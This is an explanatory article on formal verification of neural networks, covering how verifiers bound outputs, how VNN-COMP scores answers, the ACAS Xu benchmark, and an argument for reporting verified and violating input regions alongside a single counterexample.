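# Reporting verified regions alongside counterexamples in neural network verification

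## What a neural network verifier checks and what it answers

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Proof matters most where a rare wrong output can be fatal. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) lists vehicle control, avionics software and medical diagnosis. A verifier is the software that searches for the proof, and it normally gives one answer for the whole set of inputs. The same methods can also be used to divide the set into regions and report where the requirement holds, where it fails and where the question is still open.

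### The query and its three answers

A verifier treats a neural network as a function that takes a list of numbers, passes it through a chain of simpler functions called layers, and returns another list of numbers. A typical layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each, and applies an activation function to the results. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, and verification then analyzes the trained network without changing it.

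A property pairs a condition on a network's inputs with a condition on its outputs. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) write it as an implication: if x lies in one set, then f(x) must lie in another. The set of inputs is the property's domain. Perhaps the most famous example is the robustness of an image classifier. The domain is every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount, and the output condition is that all these images get the same label. For a network that controls a machine, the domain can be much wider, covering whole ranges of speeds and distances.

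The verifier searches the domain for a counterexample, which is an input whose output violates the condition. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the domain. If its method can't decide or it runs out of time, it returns "unknown" or a timeout, leaving the property undecided.

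Verifiers' result labels are easy to misread because they come from satisfiability solvers, programs that decide whether a set of constraints has a solution. In verification, the constraints describe a counterexample, so SAT ("satisfiable") means that a counterexample exists and the property is violated. UNSAT means that none exists, so the UNSAT entries in the results tables of *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) mark properties that were successfully verified.

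For example, let a network with two inputs compute f(x1, x2) = 0.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and let the property require f ≥ 0 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1. At (0, 0), ReLU(−1) = 0, so f = 0.5 and the condition holds. At (1, 1), ReLU(1) = 1, so f = −0.5 and the condition fails. A verifier that finds this counterexample can return "violated" and stop.

This network is small enough that algebra can be used to find all the violations. The output is negative exactly when x1 + x2 is greater than 1.5. These inputs form a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), which has an area of 0.125, or 12.5% of the square. The property holds on the remaining 87.5%. The verifier's answer, "violated, for instance at (1, 1)", includes neither percentage.

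### Soundness, completeness and the cost of certainty

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property is true. Developers want both because a verifier that returned "unknown" to every query would be sound but useless.

A proof that is sound in theory may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Most verifiers reason about real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. "Proved" therefore usually means proved for an idealised version of the network. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by |x| + 1. SoftSign never decreases over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic an input of 15 gives 0.9375, and an input about three millionths larger gives a smaller output, roughly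 0.93749994. Citing earlier studies, they write that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs. Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier itself. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in their own tool for speed and added checks on the accumulated error, but they concede that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

Complete verifiers can take a long time to run. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property of this kind is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but no known method can quickly find one or rule one out in every case.

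The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause has at least one true alternative. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the negation of a variable x is 1 − x, and the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)) equals 1 if at least one of the alternatives q1, q2 and q3 is true, and 0 if none is. The sum of these expressions over n clauses is n exactly when every clause is true. The network's inputs may take any value between 0 and 1, so a few extra ReLUs rule out every input that is not close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input produces the output n could therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and 3-SAT is a standard hard problem.

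The query is hard because of the ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on and returns its input, or off and returns zero. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear and the query is easy, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Practical verifiers are largely designed to avoid checking most of these combinations individually.

### Bounds, and what to do when they are too loose

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the output over a whole region, layer by layer, without trying individual points. The simplest form uses intervals. The smallest value of a weighted sum is calculated from the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. The largest value uses the opposite limits.

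On the example square, both inputs lie in [0, 1], so x1 + x2 − 1 lies in [−1, 1]. The ReLU turns that into [0, 1], and subtracting the result from 0.5 puts the output in [−0.5, 0.5]. If the lower limit had been zero or more, this single pass would have proved the property for every point in the square. Because the lower limit is −0.5, the pass doesn't prove the property. It doesn't refute it either, because computed limits can be wider than the output's true range.

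The intervals happen to be exact in this network, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a case where they are not. Let x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1], and let one layer compute y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2. Both results lie in [−2, 2]. If the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4], but y1 + y2 equals 2·x1, which lies in [−2, 2]. The computed interval is too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't track that y1 and y2 depend on the same inputs, and this excess width accumulates in a deep network.

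CROWN, a widely used family of methods, avoids much of this loss by expressing each bound as a linear function of the original inputs, so that x2 cancels. Because a ReLU is not linear, CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If the argument z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). For the example network, l = −1 and u = 1, which gives ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2 and hence f ≥ 0.5 − (x1 + x2)/2 throughout the square. This bound still falls to −0.5 at (1, 1), as any valid lower bound must.

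A verifier that computes bounds and then stops is sound but incomplete. Branch and bound adds completeness. When the bounds over a region are too loose to settle the property, the tool splits the problem and computes new, usually tighter bounds for each part. It repeats this until it has proved every part, found a counterexample, or run out of time. It can split on an input, which cuts a box into smaller boxes, or on a ReLU, which separates the inputs that switch it on from those that leave it off. In the example, one split on the only ReLU settles the property. With the ReLU off, f is 0.5 throughout, and with it on, f equals 1.5 − x1 − x2, which drops to −0.5 at the corner (1, 1).

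Real networks need many more splits, but often far fewer than the worst case. In experiments on networks with 300 ReLUs, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough to fix the state of the rest.

### How the field keeps score

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers on shared problems every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition, held in Lisbon in July. Each competition instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and each tool gives one answer per instance.

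| Answer | Label | Evidence that comes with it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property proved | UNSAT | none required | 10 if correct |
| Property violated | SAT | one failing input | 10 if correct |
| Unknown, timeout or crash | none | none | 0 |
| Any incorrect answer | SAT or UNSAT | – | −150 |

The penalty for one wrong answer cancels the points from fifteen correct ones, so returning "unknown" is better than returning a doubtful answer. A partial proof earns no points, so a tool that has proved the property on almost all of the domain when its time runs out scores zero, the same as a tool that crashed while loading the network.

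The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers run the counterexample from the tool that reports a violation through a reference program to check whether the output breaks the condition. Earlier editions allowed a small numerical tolerance in this check, so two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct, with one tool proving the property as written and another violating a slightly loosened version of it. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001 still earns its points but can no longer overturn another tool's proof. No comparable check exists yet for "proved" answers, and Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

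The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track correctly, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal entry, searches for a counterexample and computes bounds of the same family, but never branches. It answered 1,551 correctly. The gap roughly measures what branching and years of engineering add. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second with 3,108 correct answers.

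Verifiers are less reliably sound in practice than in theory. NeuralSAT came fourth overall even though the competition's organisers counted 94 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. SobolBox, another entrant, uses sampling and optimisation, and returns UNSAT when the outputs it has found show no sign of a violation. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition's totals list its 204 UNSAT answers in the same column as other tools' proofs.

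Verifiers still return "unknown" for some queries. For a new benchmark, one of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries for six image classifiers, allowing 1,000 seconds for each query. It reached no answer on 2,994 of them, about 5%, and for one of the six networks the share was 14%. The networks' developers had trained them specifically to be robust and to permit such proofs.

### ACAS Xu

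One of the competition's benchmarks uses networks for ACAS Xu that Katz and colleagues used to evaluate their verifier. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether to turn and how sharply. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. The benchmark networks are an early prototype of that replacement.

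Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five possible values) and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (divided into nine steps). Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. Its five outputs are scores for the possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict", meaning that the aircraft can hold its course, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

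Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 2 says that if the intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft, "clear of conflict" must never receive the highest score, which marks the worst of the five options. The intruder must be at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres) and fly at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Both angles may take any value. This requirement is modest because "clear of conflict" only has to be better than at least one other option, not the best of the five.

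Most of the networks nevertheless fail it. According to Katz and colleagues, the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so after recommending a turn they can keep recommending one even when the intruder is far away, and this later turned out to be acceptable. A "violated" result means that a network breaks the property as written, and engineers still have to judge whether the behaviour is a fault.

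Verifiers have become much faster on this benchmark. In 2017 *Reluplex* took about four and a half days to prove property 1, a close relative of property 2, on 41 of the networks, and it timed out on the other four. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries correctly within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 and found 47 violated. Each violation came with one failing input from a five-dimensional range of encounters.

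## The argument for reporting regions instead of one verdict

The argument for a region report has four premises. First, a counterexample refutes the claim that every input in the domain satisfies the property, but it doesn't show how many inputs fail or where they are. Second, two networks that both get the answer "violated" can therefore differ greatly. Third, a proof for one part of the domain stays valid when the property fails in another part. Fourth, someone can act on the differences between such networks. Only this last premise is empirical, and the best evidence for it comes from research on ordinary software, where the same argument appeared more than a decade ago.

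### What one counterexample leaves open

Changing a single constant in the example network (the middle row below) changes the share of failing inputs dramatically, yet (1, 1) remains a counterexample:

| Network | Output at (1, 1) | Inputs that fail | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.4) | −0.1 | x1 + x2 > 1.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | −0.5 | x1 + x2 > 1.5 | 12.5% |
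| 0.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) | −1.5 | x1 + x2 > 0.5 | 87.5% |

A verifier can give the same answer for all three networks: "violated, for instance at (1, 1)".

A counterexample carries slightly more information than the premise allows. ReLU networks are continuous, so when the output at one point is below the limit, nearby inputs fail too. A bound on how steeply the output can change gives a minimum size for the failing area. In the original example network, the output changes by no more than the sum of the sizes of the changes in the two inputs. An output of −0.5 at (1, 1) therefore means that every input less than 0.5 away, measured by that sum, also fails. These inputs make up the entire triangle. For a deep network, provable bounds on steepness are usually too loose to guarantee more than a tiny failing neighbourhood. They also give only a minimum, so any number of other failures may exist elsewhere.

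Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (the # sign marks a counting problem), point out that a "violated" answer, unlike a "proved" one, leaves open how many inputs fail and how likely the network is to meet one in ordinary use. In their example, a small network must never give a negative output on the unit square. A verifier can return the single failing input (1, 0), but the network fails at 8,951 of 10,201 grid points, or about 88%. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same uncertainty for agents that learn by trial and error. An engineer who sees only "violated" can't tell whether the agent breaks the rule almost always or only in extremely rare cases.

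### Networks that share a verdict

In their counting paper, Marzari and colleagues report that property 2 of the ACAS Xu benchmark, the requirement for distant and much slower intruders, fails on 34 of the 45 networks. Their list includes network 3.3, which a verifier proved safe in the same paper, so the correct number is probably 33. An engineer who has only the verdicts sees more than thirty identical results and has no basis for ranking them.

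Networks with the same verdict can violate a property on very different shares of the domain. Marzari and colleagues examined three small networks of identical design, generated from different random seeds, and found by exact counting that they violate the same property on about 21%, 55% and 68% of the domain.

The ACAS Xu networks are harder to rank by violation rate than the argument implies. Exact counting did not finish within 24 hours on any of the listed networks, so the team estimated an interval for each network's violation rate. All 34 intervals contain the range from 2.35% to 2.50%, so based on these estimates alone, the networks could all have the same rate. Even the interval for network 3.3, which has no failing inputs, runs from 0% to 2.54%. The networks may still differ, so these results don't refute the premise, but replacing a verdict with a rough percentage doesn't automatically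 produce a ranking.

A ranking of these networks also has no clear use, because each one covers a different situation and nobody chooses between them. At most, a ranking would show which network to repair first. Model selection makes more sense when developers have trained several networks for the same job.

Two networks with the same violation rate can differ in where they fail. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a model that fails only in a small area around the counterexample with one that fails in many scattered areas.

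They can also differ in how badly they fail. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, use the example of a robot that reads road signs. Confusing "stop" with "yield" is a smaller mistake than taking either for a speed limit, but an ordinary verifier returns "not robust" in both cases. Marzari et al. arrange the outputs in a hierarchy, with "stop" and "yield" grouped as critical safety signs, so that a verifier can report that the network's errors stay within the group. This refines the output side of the property, whereas a region report divides the input side, and a developer could use both.

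### A proof for part of the domain

A claim about every input in the square is equivalent to two claims, one about every input in the left half and one about every input in the right. If the claim about the right half is false, the claim about the left half can still be true, and a proof of it remains valid.

The example network shows how little computation such partial proofs can take. In the left half of the square, x1 is at most 0.5, so x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −1 and 0.5, the ReLU returns at most 0.5, and the output is never below 0. One pass of interval arithmetic proves the property there. Cutting the right half at x2 = 0.5 gives two quarters. In the lower quarter, x1 + x2 − 1 again cannot exceed 0.5, so another pass proves the property. The upper quarter contains the counterexample (1, 1). After two cuts, the property is proved on 75% of the square, and every failure lies in the remaining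 25%.

Verifiers that use branch and bound often produce partial proofs like these anyway. When such a tool stops at a violation, it may already have proved the property on much of the domain, but it reports only a single verdict for the whole domain.

The premise holds, however, only for properties that judge each input separately. Some properties compare two inputs, such as the requirement that a credit model treat two applicants alike if they differ only in sex. Proving this within each half of the domain leaves out every pair with one applicant in each half. A region proof also covers only a single evaluation of the network. If the network steers a vehicle, its outputs can move the vehicle out of the verified region a moment later.

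Conclusions about the whole domain also require a complete list of regions. The tool VERAPAK sorts a box of inputs into safe and unsafe regions and keeps splitting whatever it can't classify. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, warn that a bug that drops a subregion or makes two overlap would silently invalidate the tool's guarantees. The proof for each region would still hold, but any statement about the total, such as "all violations lie in this corner" or "97% verified", would no longer be justified. The team modelled the splitting procedure in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that it terminates and divides boxes correctly. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but the tool runs in Python and rounds, so they also tested the Python code against the conditions in the model.

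### Who could act on a region report

In their counting paper, Marzari and colleagues propose several uses that need only a count. A developer could select the safest of several models, train a network to reduce its violations, or, if the count reflects how often each input occurs, estimate the probability of an unsafe action. Developers need the failing inputs themselves to build a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions while the system runs, or to add those inputs to the training data. The team therefore moved from counting to enumeration in the sequel, where they argue that a count does not show which inputs are safe and that developers need to know where the unsafe areas are to patch them by retraining.

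Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *PREMAP* that a robustness verdict covers only the neighbourhood of one input and gives no finer-grained picture of the network's behaviour. Their method instead approximates a region called a preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to a chosen kind of output. For a network that drives a car, one preimage is the set of car positions at which it steers left. The intended uses include calculating what proportion of inputs satisfies a property and reasoning about the system that contains the network.

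They also define a "quantitative property", which adds a required share p to the usual two conditions. The property holds if at least a share p of the input set, by volume, produces an allowed output. In one of their examples, a network that assigns a vehicle's position to one of four parking lots must choose the first lot for at least 90% of the positions in that lot. An ordinary property corresponds to p = 1, and smaller values of p are informative when it fails. The example network from the previous section would pass at p = 0.85 and fail at p = 0.9.

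Most of these uses are still proposals. Marzari and colleagues leave the use of violation counts in training to future work, and the sequel does the same for retraining on enumerated regions. Zhang and colleagues check quantitative properties, but checking a percentage doesn't show that it changed anyone's decision. Software is a better place to look for evidence that partial results change what people or tools can do.

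### The precedent in software verification

A software model checker exhaustively searches a program's possible states for one that breaks the specification. Like a network verifier, it can give up without an answer. *Conditional Model Checking* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) states that giving up without any useful result is by far the most common outcome in practice, even though the tool may have done a great deal of work by then.

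Beyer and colleagues proposed that a model checker should always return a condition, Ψ, such that the program meets its specification as long as it stays in states that satisfy Ψ. If the whole program is correct, Ψ is simply "true". If one of two branches contains an error, Ψ covers the correct branch, and the tool also reports the path that leads to the error. If the tool gets stuck in one branch, Ψ covers the branch that it finished. A weaker condition is a better result because it admits more states. Beyer and colleagues suggest comparing tools by how weak their conditions are, whereas VNN-COMP gives no points for a partial proof.

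The main benefit, in their view, is that a second tool can continue where the first one stopped. In one of their examples, a program has two branches. The first counts to a million in a loop, and the second multiplies two variables. An analysis that uses logical formulas can handle the loop but not the multiplication. An analysis that tracks exact values can handle the multiplication, but it would have to run the loop a million times. Neither can prove the program correct alone. When the formula-based analysis reports that only the check after the multiplication remains unproven, the value-tracking analysis verifies that check and completes the proof.

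On 24 harder benchmark programs, with a 15-minute limit, the value-tracking analysis solved none and the formula-based analysis solved three. Running one after the other also solved three. When the first analysis passed its condition to the second, the pair solved 22, and the total running time fell from about 19,000 seconds to 3,600.

Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2012) independently developed a related idea in *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions*. Static checkers analyze a program without running it, and their results often depend on assumptions that the user never sees, such as that integers never get too large and overflow. Christakis and colleagues write each assumption into the program at the point where the checker makes it, then label every required condition as fully verified, verified under listed assumptions, or not verified.

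Their example is a short method that receives two objects, each holding a non-zero number. If the numbers have the same sign, the method flips the sign of the first, so the product it returns should be negative. This fails if a multiplication overflows, or if both arguments are the same object, because flipping one number then flips the other. The checker Clousot reports no error because it assumes that neither case occurs. Pex, an automatic test generator, finds the shared-object error but misses the overflow. When the assumptions are written into the program, Pex searches for inputs that break them and finds both errors.

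Partial verification also shrank the test suites for a class of about 270 lines by 58% to 66%, since fully verified methods no longer needed tests. The method records shortcuts deliberately built into a checker, but it does not record bugs in the checker itself.

Both lines of work continued. *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz) uses partial results to steer test generation. *Towards Cooperative Software Verification with Test Generation and Formal Verification* (Lemberger, 2024) lists conditional testing, which combines existing test generators, among the techniques that followed.

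This is good evidence that partial results can be useful, but it only partly applies to neural networks. A programmer who reads a condition such as "the second branch is still open" knows where to look. A network has no branches that are meaningful in this way. For one ACAS Xu network, the sequel by Marzari and colleagues lists 2,462 safe regions for property 2, each a box in five dimensions, and few engineers could make sense of such a list without further tools. The most impressive software results also concern programs on which the first tool had stopped without an answer. A stronger tool can often complete such a proof, but no tool can prove a false property. The precedent therefore supports region reports more strongly for "unknown" than for "violated", where a person has to decide what to do about the failing part.

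### Objections

Perhaps the most serious objection is that attackers don't choose inputs at random. Someone who can submit any input will submit one that fails. None of the three networks in the table above is safer than the others against a person who knows about (1, 1). Small failing areas can be dangerous even without an attacker. Corsi and colleagues trained thousands of agents on two tasks, one of them robot navigation, and found that adversarial inputs can cluster in small regions that ordinary tests are unlikely to hit, and that a few such inputs had a major impact on safety. A low violation rate is therefore weak reassurance. The location of the verified regions can still help against an attacker, but only if the system refuses or handles differently every input outside them, not just the known counterexamples.

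Another objection is that engineers choose a domain because the system has to work in all of it. A collision avoidance system has to handle every encounter, so a proof for most encounters may not satisfy anyone. This is true, and a region report doesn't turn a failure into a pass. The first line of a report on property 2 should still read "violated". But properties and domains also reflect people's judgement, as Marzari and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on output hierarchies. Katz and colleagues report that the networks' behaviour on property 2 later turned out to be acceptable. An engineer deciding whether such behaviour is acceptable needs to know in which encounters a network gives the unwanted advice, and a single failing input is a poor basis for that decision.

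A developer can use the same flexibility to excuse a bad model, because almost any network satisfies almost any property somewhere. The worst network in the table fails on 87.5% of the square but satisfies the property everywhere on the triangle where x1 + x2 is at most 0.5. A developer who narrows the domain to that triangle after seeing the results could call this network "fully verified".

The remedy is to set the domain in advance and report the proved, falsified and undecided parts as shares of that original domain. Any later restriction is then a new requirement that needs a reason other than the failure itself, and something in the running system has to enforce it. The work on explicit assumptions takes a similar approach. When a checker assumes that two arguments are different objects, the assumption stays attached to the result, and later tools still have to prove it or test what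 happens when it is false.

A counterexample may also be a sign of a wider fault. If the training data contained few examples of some situation, the network may behave badly in related situations outside the domain, or violate properties that nobody has written down. The ACAS Xu networks' bias towards repeating their previous advice suggests that their violations of property 2 are not isolated.

This limits what one can conclude from a verified region, but it doesn't weaken the proof, which doesn't depend on why the network behaves as it does. The proof covers only one property, one set of inputs and one version of the network. Corsi and colleagues found that unsafe regions move unpredictably during training, so retraining a network to repair one region can make the results for the others out of date. Developers who find a counterexample should look for its cause even if the verified regions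 cover nearly all inputs.

### When a single verdict is enough

If a verifier proves the property on the whole domain, its verdict is already a complete region report with a single verified region.

A single verdict is also enough when any failure leads to the same decision. A certification body that accepts no violations needs to know only whether one exists. Developers who plan to retrain after every failure mainly need a counterexample quickly. In the experiments by Marzari and colleagues, an ordinary verifier found one for network 2.7 in about eight seconds, while estimating the violation rate took four hours. A single verdict is enough, too, if an attacker can reach every input in the domain and the system cannot treat some inputs differently from others.

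Sometimes the regions are hard to use because the domain is only a sample. In a robustness test, for example, the domain may consist of tiny changes to one photograph. Knowing exactly which changes are harmless has little operational value if the system will never receive that photograph again. The useful figure is then the number of photographs for which the proof succeeded.

A lone "unknown" is much harder to justify, because the user can't tell whether the tool ran out of time with 1% of the domain left to check or all of it.

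## How counterexamples guide the division of the input space

A branch-and-bound verifier keeps a list of the parts of the domain it has not yet settled. In the pseudocode of *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), for example, the tool removes a part from this list once the bounds prove the property on it. A tool that splits the domain into boxes could therefore report at any point in the run what share of the domain it has verified.

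Ordinary tools discard the record of verified regions when they find a counterexample. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) describes one such tool, Charon. For each region, Charon first runs an attack, which is a fast search for a failing input. An attack that finds none doesn't prove the region safe, so Charon then attempts a proof. If the proof also fails, Charon splits the region in two and repeats the process on each part. If the attack succeeds in the hundredth region, Charon returns only that input, and the user never sees the proofs for earlier regions.

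If a tool stops at the first counterexample, how much it has proved by then depends on the order in which it explores the parts. Developers usually want a quick verdict, so some tools start with the parts most likely to contain a counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of BaB Trees* (Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025) reports that a better order made verification up to 25 times faster for networks that read handwritten digits and up to 80 times faster for networks that classify small photographs. But a tool that stops sooner has proved less, so a useful region report needs a tool that continues after finding a counterexample.

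### A loop that continues

VERAPAK, developed at Utah State University, keeps going. Its design goes back to a master's thesis by Smith (2020), *Formal Verification of the Adversarial Robustness Property of Deep Neural Networks*, which argued for collecting many counterexamples from all over the domain so that developers can retrain the network on them. In the current version, as Davis and colleagues describe it, the loop works as follows:

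1. VERAPAK puts the whole domain, as a single box, into a queue of undecided boxes.
2. It takes a box from the queue and checks whether any counterexample it already knows lies inside.
3. If one does, VERAPAK splits the box. It sends the piece with the counterexample to the verifier and returns the other pieces to the queue.
4. If none does, the whole box goes to the verifier.
5. If the verifier reaches an answer, VERAPAK marks the box as safe or unsafe. (It calls a box unsafe as soon as it contains one counterexample, though other tools use the word differently.)
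6. If the verifier can't decide, or the box is too large for it, VERAPAK splits the box, runs an attack on each piece and returns the pieces to the queue.
7. The loop ends when the queue is empty or time runs out.

In the third step, a counterexample guides the division. The property cannot be proved on a box that contains a known counterexample, but the inputs around the counterexample may still be safe, so VERAPAK splits them off and examines them separately.

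VERAPAK can use the fast gradient sign method as one of its attacks. The method calculates how the output responds to a small change in each input, then moves every input by a fixed step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. This needs far less computation than a proof because it takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. VERAPAK then runs the resulting point through the network to check that it is a violation.

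In the example network, f(x1, x2) = 0.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), this attack fails from the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5). The argument of the ReLU is exactly zero there, and software usually treats the ReLU as flat at that point, so the attack has no direction to follow. From the centre of the upper right quarter, (0.75, 0.75), the output falls as either input grows, and increasing each by 0.25 reaches (1, 1). Anderson and colleagues make the general point that smaller regions make both counterexamples and proofs easier to find.

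Repeating the attack from the same starting point only produces more points along the same line. Smith therefore applied the gradient step only to the inputs with the most influence on the output and changed the others at random, which spreads the counterexamples more widely.

VERAPAK splits a box by cutting the ranges of M inputs, usually the widest, into d equal slices each, which gives d^M smaller boxes. For example, cutting both sides of a 10 by 8 rectangle into four gives 16 rectangles of 2.5 by 2. Cutting every input at once is only possible when there are few inputs. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784, and halving the range of each would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

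Smith tested four ways of choosing which inputs to cut on three image classifiers, and cutting the widest input first found the most counterexamples on all three. After five minutes on the digit classifier, the tool had found 12,160 counterexamples, and 41,502 boxes were still waiting for verification. The loop therefore finds many failures, but the results provide little evidence about verified regions because the comparison did not count them. The thesis also used a very weak verifier, which tested every possible input in a box one at a time and returned no result if there were more than about 10,000.

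### The example square, split by split

Suppose that each split halves the range of both inputs and that the verifier uses interval bounds. After the first split, into quarters, the verifier proves the property on 75% of the square, as calculated earlier, and the attack finds the counterexample (1, 1) in the remaining quarter.

The next split cuts that quarter into four boxes with sides of 0.25. In the box closest to the centre of the square, both inputs are at most 0.75, so x1 + x2 is at most 1.5 and the property holds. In the box that contains (1, 1), both inputs are at least 0.75, so every input fails except the corner (0.75, 0.75), where the output is exactly 0. In each of the other two boxes, x1 + x2 runs from 1.25 to 1.75, and half of the inputs fail.

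The table shows further steps of the process. It ignores single corner points such as (0.75, 0.75), which have no area, although a strict tool would keep splitting around them.

| Rounds of splitting | Verified | Wholly violating | Undecided | Undecided boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | 81.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 2 |
| 3 | 84.375% | 9.375% | 6.25% | 4 |
| 6 | 87.11% | 12.11% | 0.78% | 32 |
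| 9 | 87.45% | 12.45% | 0.10% | 256 |

The table lists a box as undecided if the bounds can neither prove the property nor show that every input fails. An attack would quickly find a counterexample in each of these boxes, and the box would then count as a falsified region even though half of its inputs are safe.

The verified share of the input space approaches the true value of 87.5%, and the share made up of boxes where every input violates the property approaches 12.5%. Each round halves the undecided area and doubles the number of undecided boxes.

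### Why boxes on the boundary never disappear

The line x1 + x2 = 1.5 separates the safe inputs from the failing ones. Any box that this line passes through contains inputs of both kinds, and so do some of the smaller boxes after a split. Because the line is diagonal and the sides of the boxes are parallel to the axes, no finite number of boxes can follow it exactly. Repeated halving can fail to match even a boundary that is parallel to an axis. If a network failed exactly when x1 was greater than 0.7, one cut at 0.7 would separate the two kinds of input, but halving never produces a cut exactly there.

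A loop that worked with exact real numbers would therefore never finish, so a tool needs a rule for when to stop dividing small boxes. Smith based this rule on the precision of the data. In an 8-bit image, each pixel's brightness is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a box that lies strictly between two neighbouring values contains no possible image and the tool can drop it.

Davis and colleagues rely on the limits of computer arithmetic. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so a computer can halve an interval of width 1 at most 149 times. But between 0.5 and 1, where the boundary of the example lies, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻²⁴ apart, so halving has to stop after 24 rounds, with about 8.4 million undecided boxes. This is manageable with two inputs, but a network with five inputs could have more than 10²⁷ undecided boxes at a similar resolution.

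Charon avoids the problem by allowing a small error in the output instead. It may report an input as a counterexample if the output comes within a chosen tolerance δ of a violation. With δ = 0.01, any input in the example with an output of 0.01 or less counts as a failure. This turns the boundary line into a thin band, and a small enough box near it either can be verified or contains an input that counts as a failure. A proof from Charon is still sound, but a "violated" answer may be wrong for a network that satisfies the property by less than δ.

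The number of boundary boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If a tool cuts each of n inputs into m slices, it creates mⁿ boxes, and a surface that runs across the whole domain passes through roughly mⁿ⁻¹ of them. With 128 slices per input, that is about 128 boxes for two inputs, 268 million for five and 9 × 10¹⁸ for ten. (The example has only 64 because its boundary crosses just one quarter of the square.) Tools can reduce these numbers by leaving unimportant inputs uncut and splitting only the boxes that need it, but the growth still makes box-based region reports most practical for networks with few inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu.

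### Counting every violation

VERAPAK's attack can show that a box contains failures, but no number of failing samples can prove that every input in a box fails. The exact counting algorithm of Marzari and colleagues gets such a proof by running an ordinary verifier twice on each box. The first query looks for an input that violates the property, and if there is none, the whole box is safe. The second query negates the property and looks for an input that satisfies it, and if there is none, the whole box fails. If both kinds of input exist, the algorithm halves the box and repeats both queries on each half. At the end, it adds up the sizes of the wholly violating boxes and divides the total by the size of the domain.

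To ensure this process ends, Marzari and colleagues treat the domain as a grid of points instead of a continuous space. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, the example square has 10,201 points, and 1,275 of them (12.5%) fail. A coarser grid saves time, but it can miss failures between the points.

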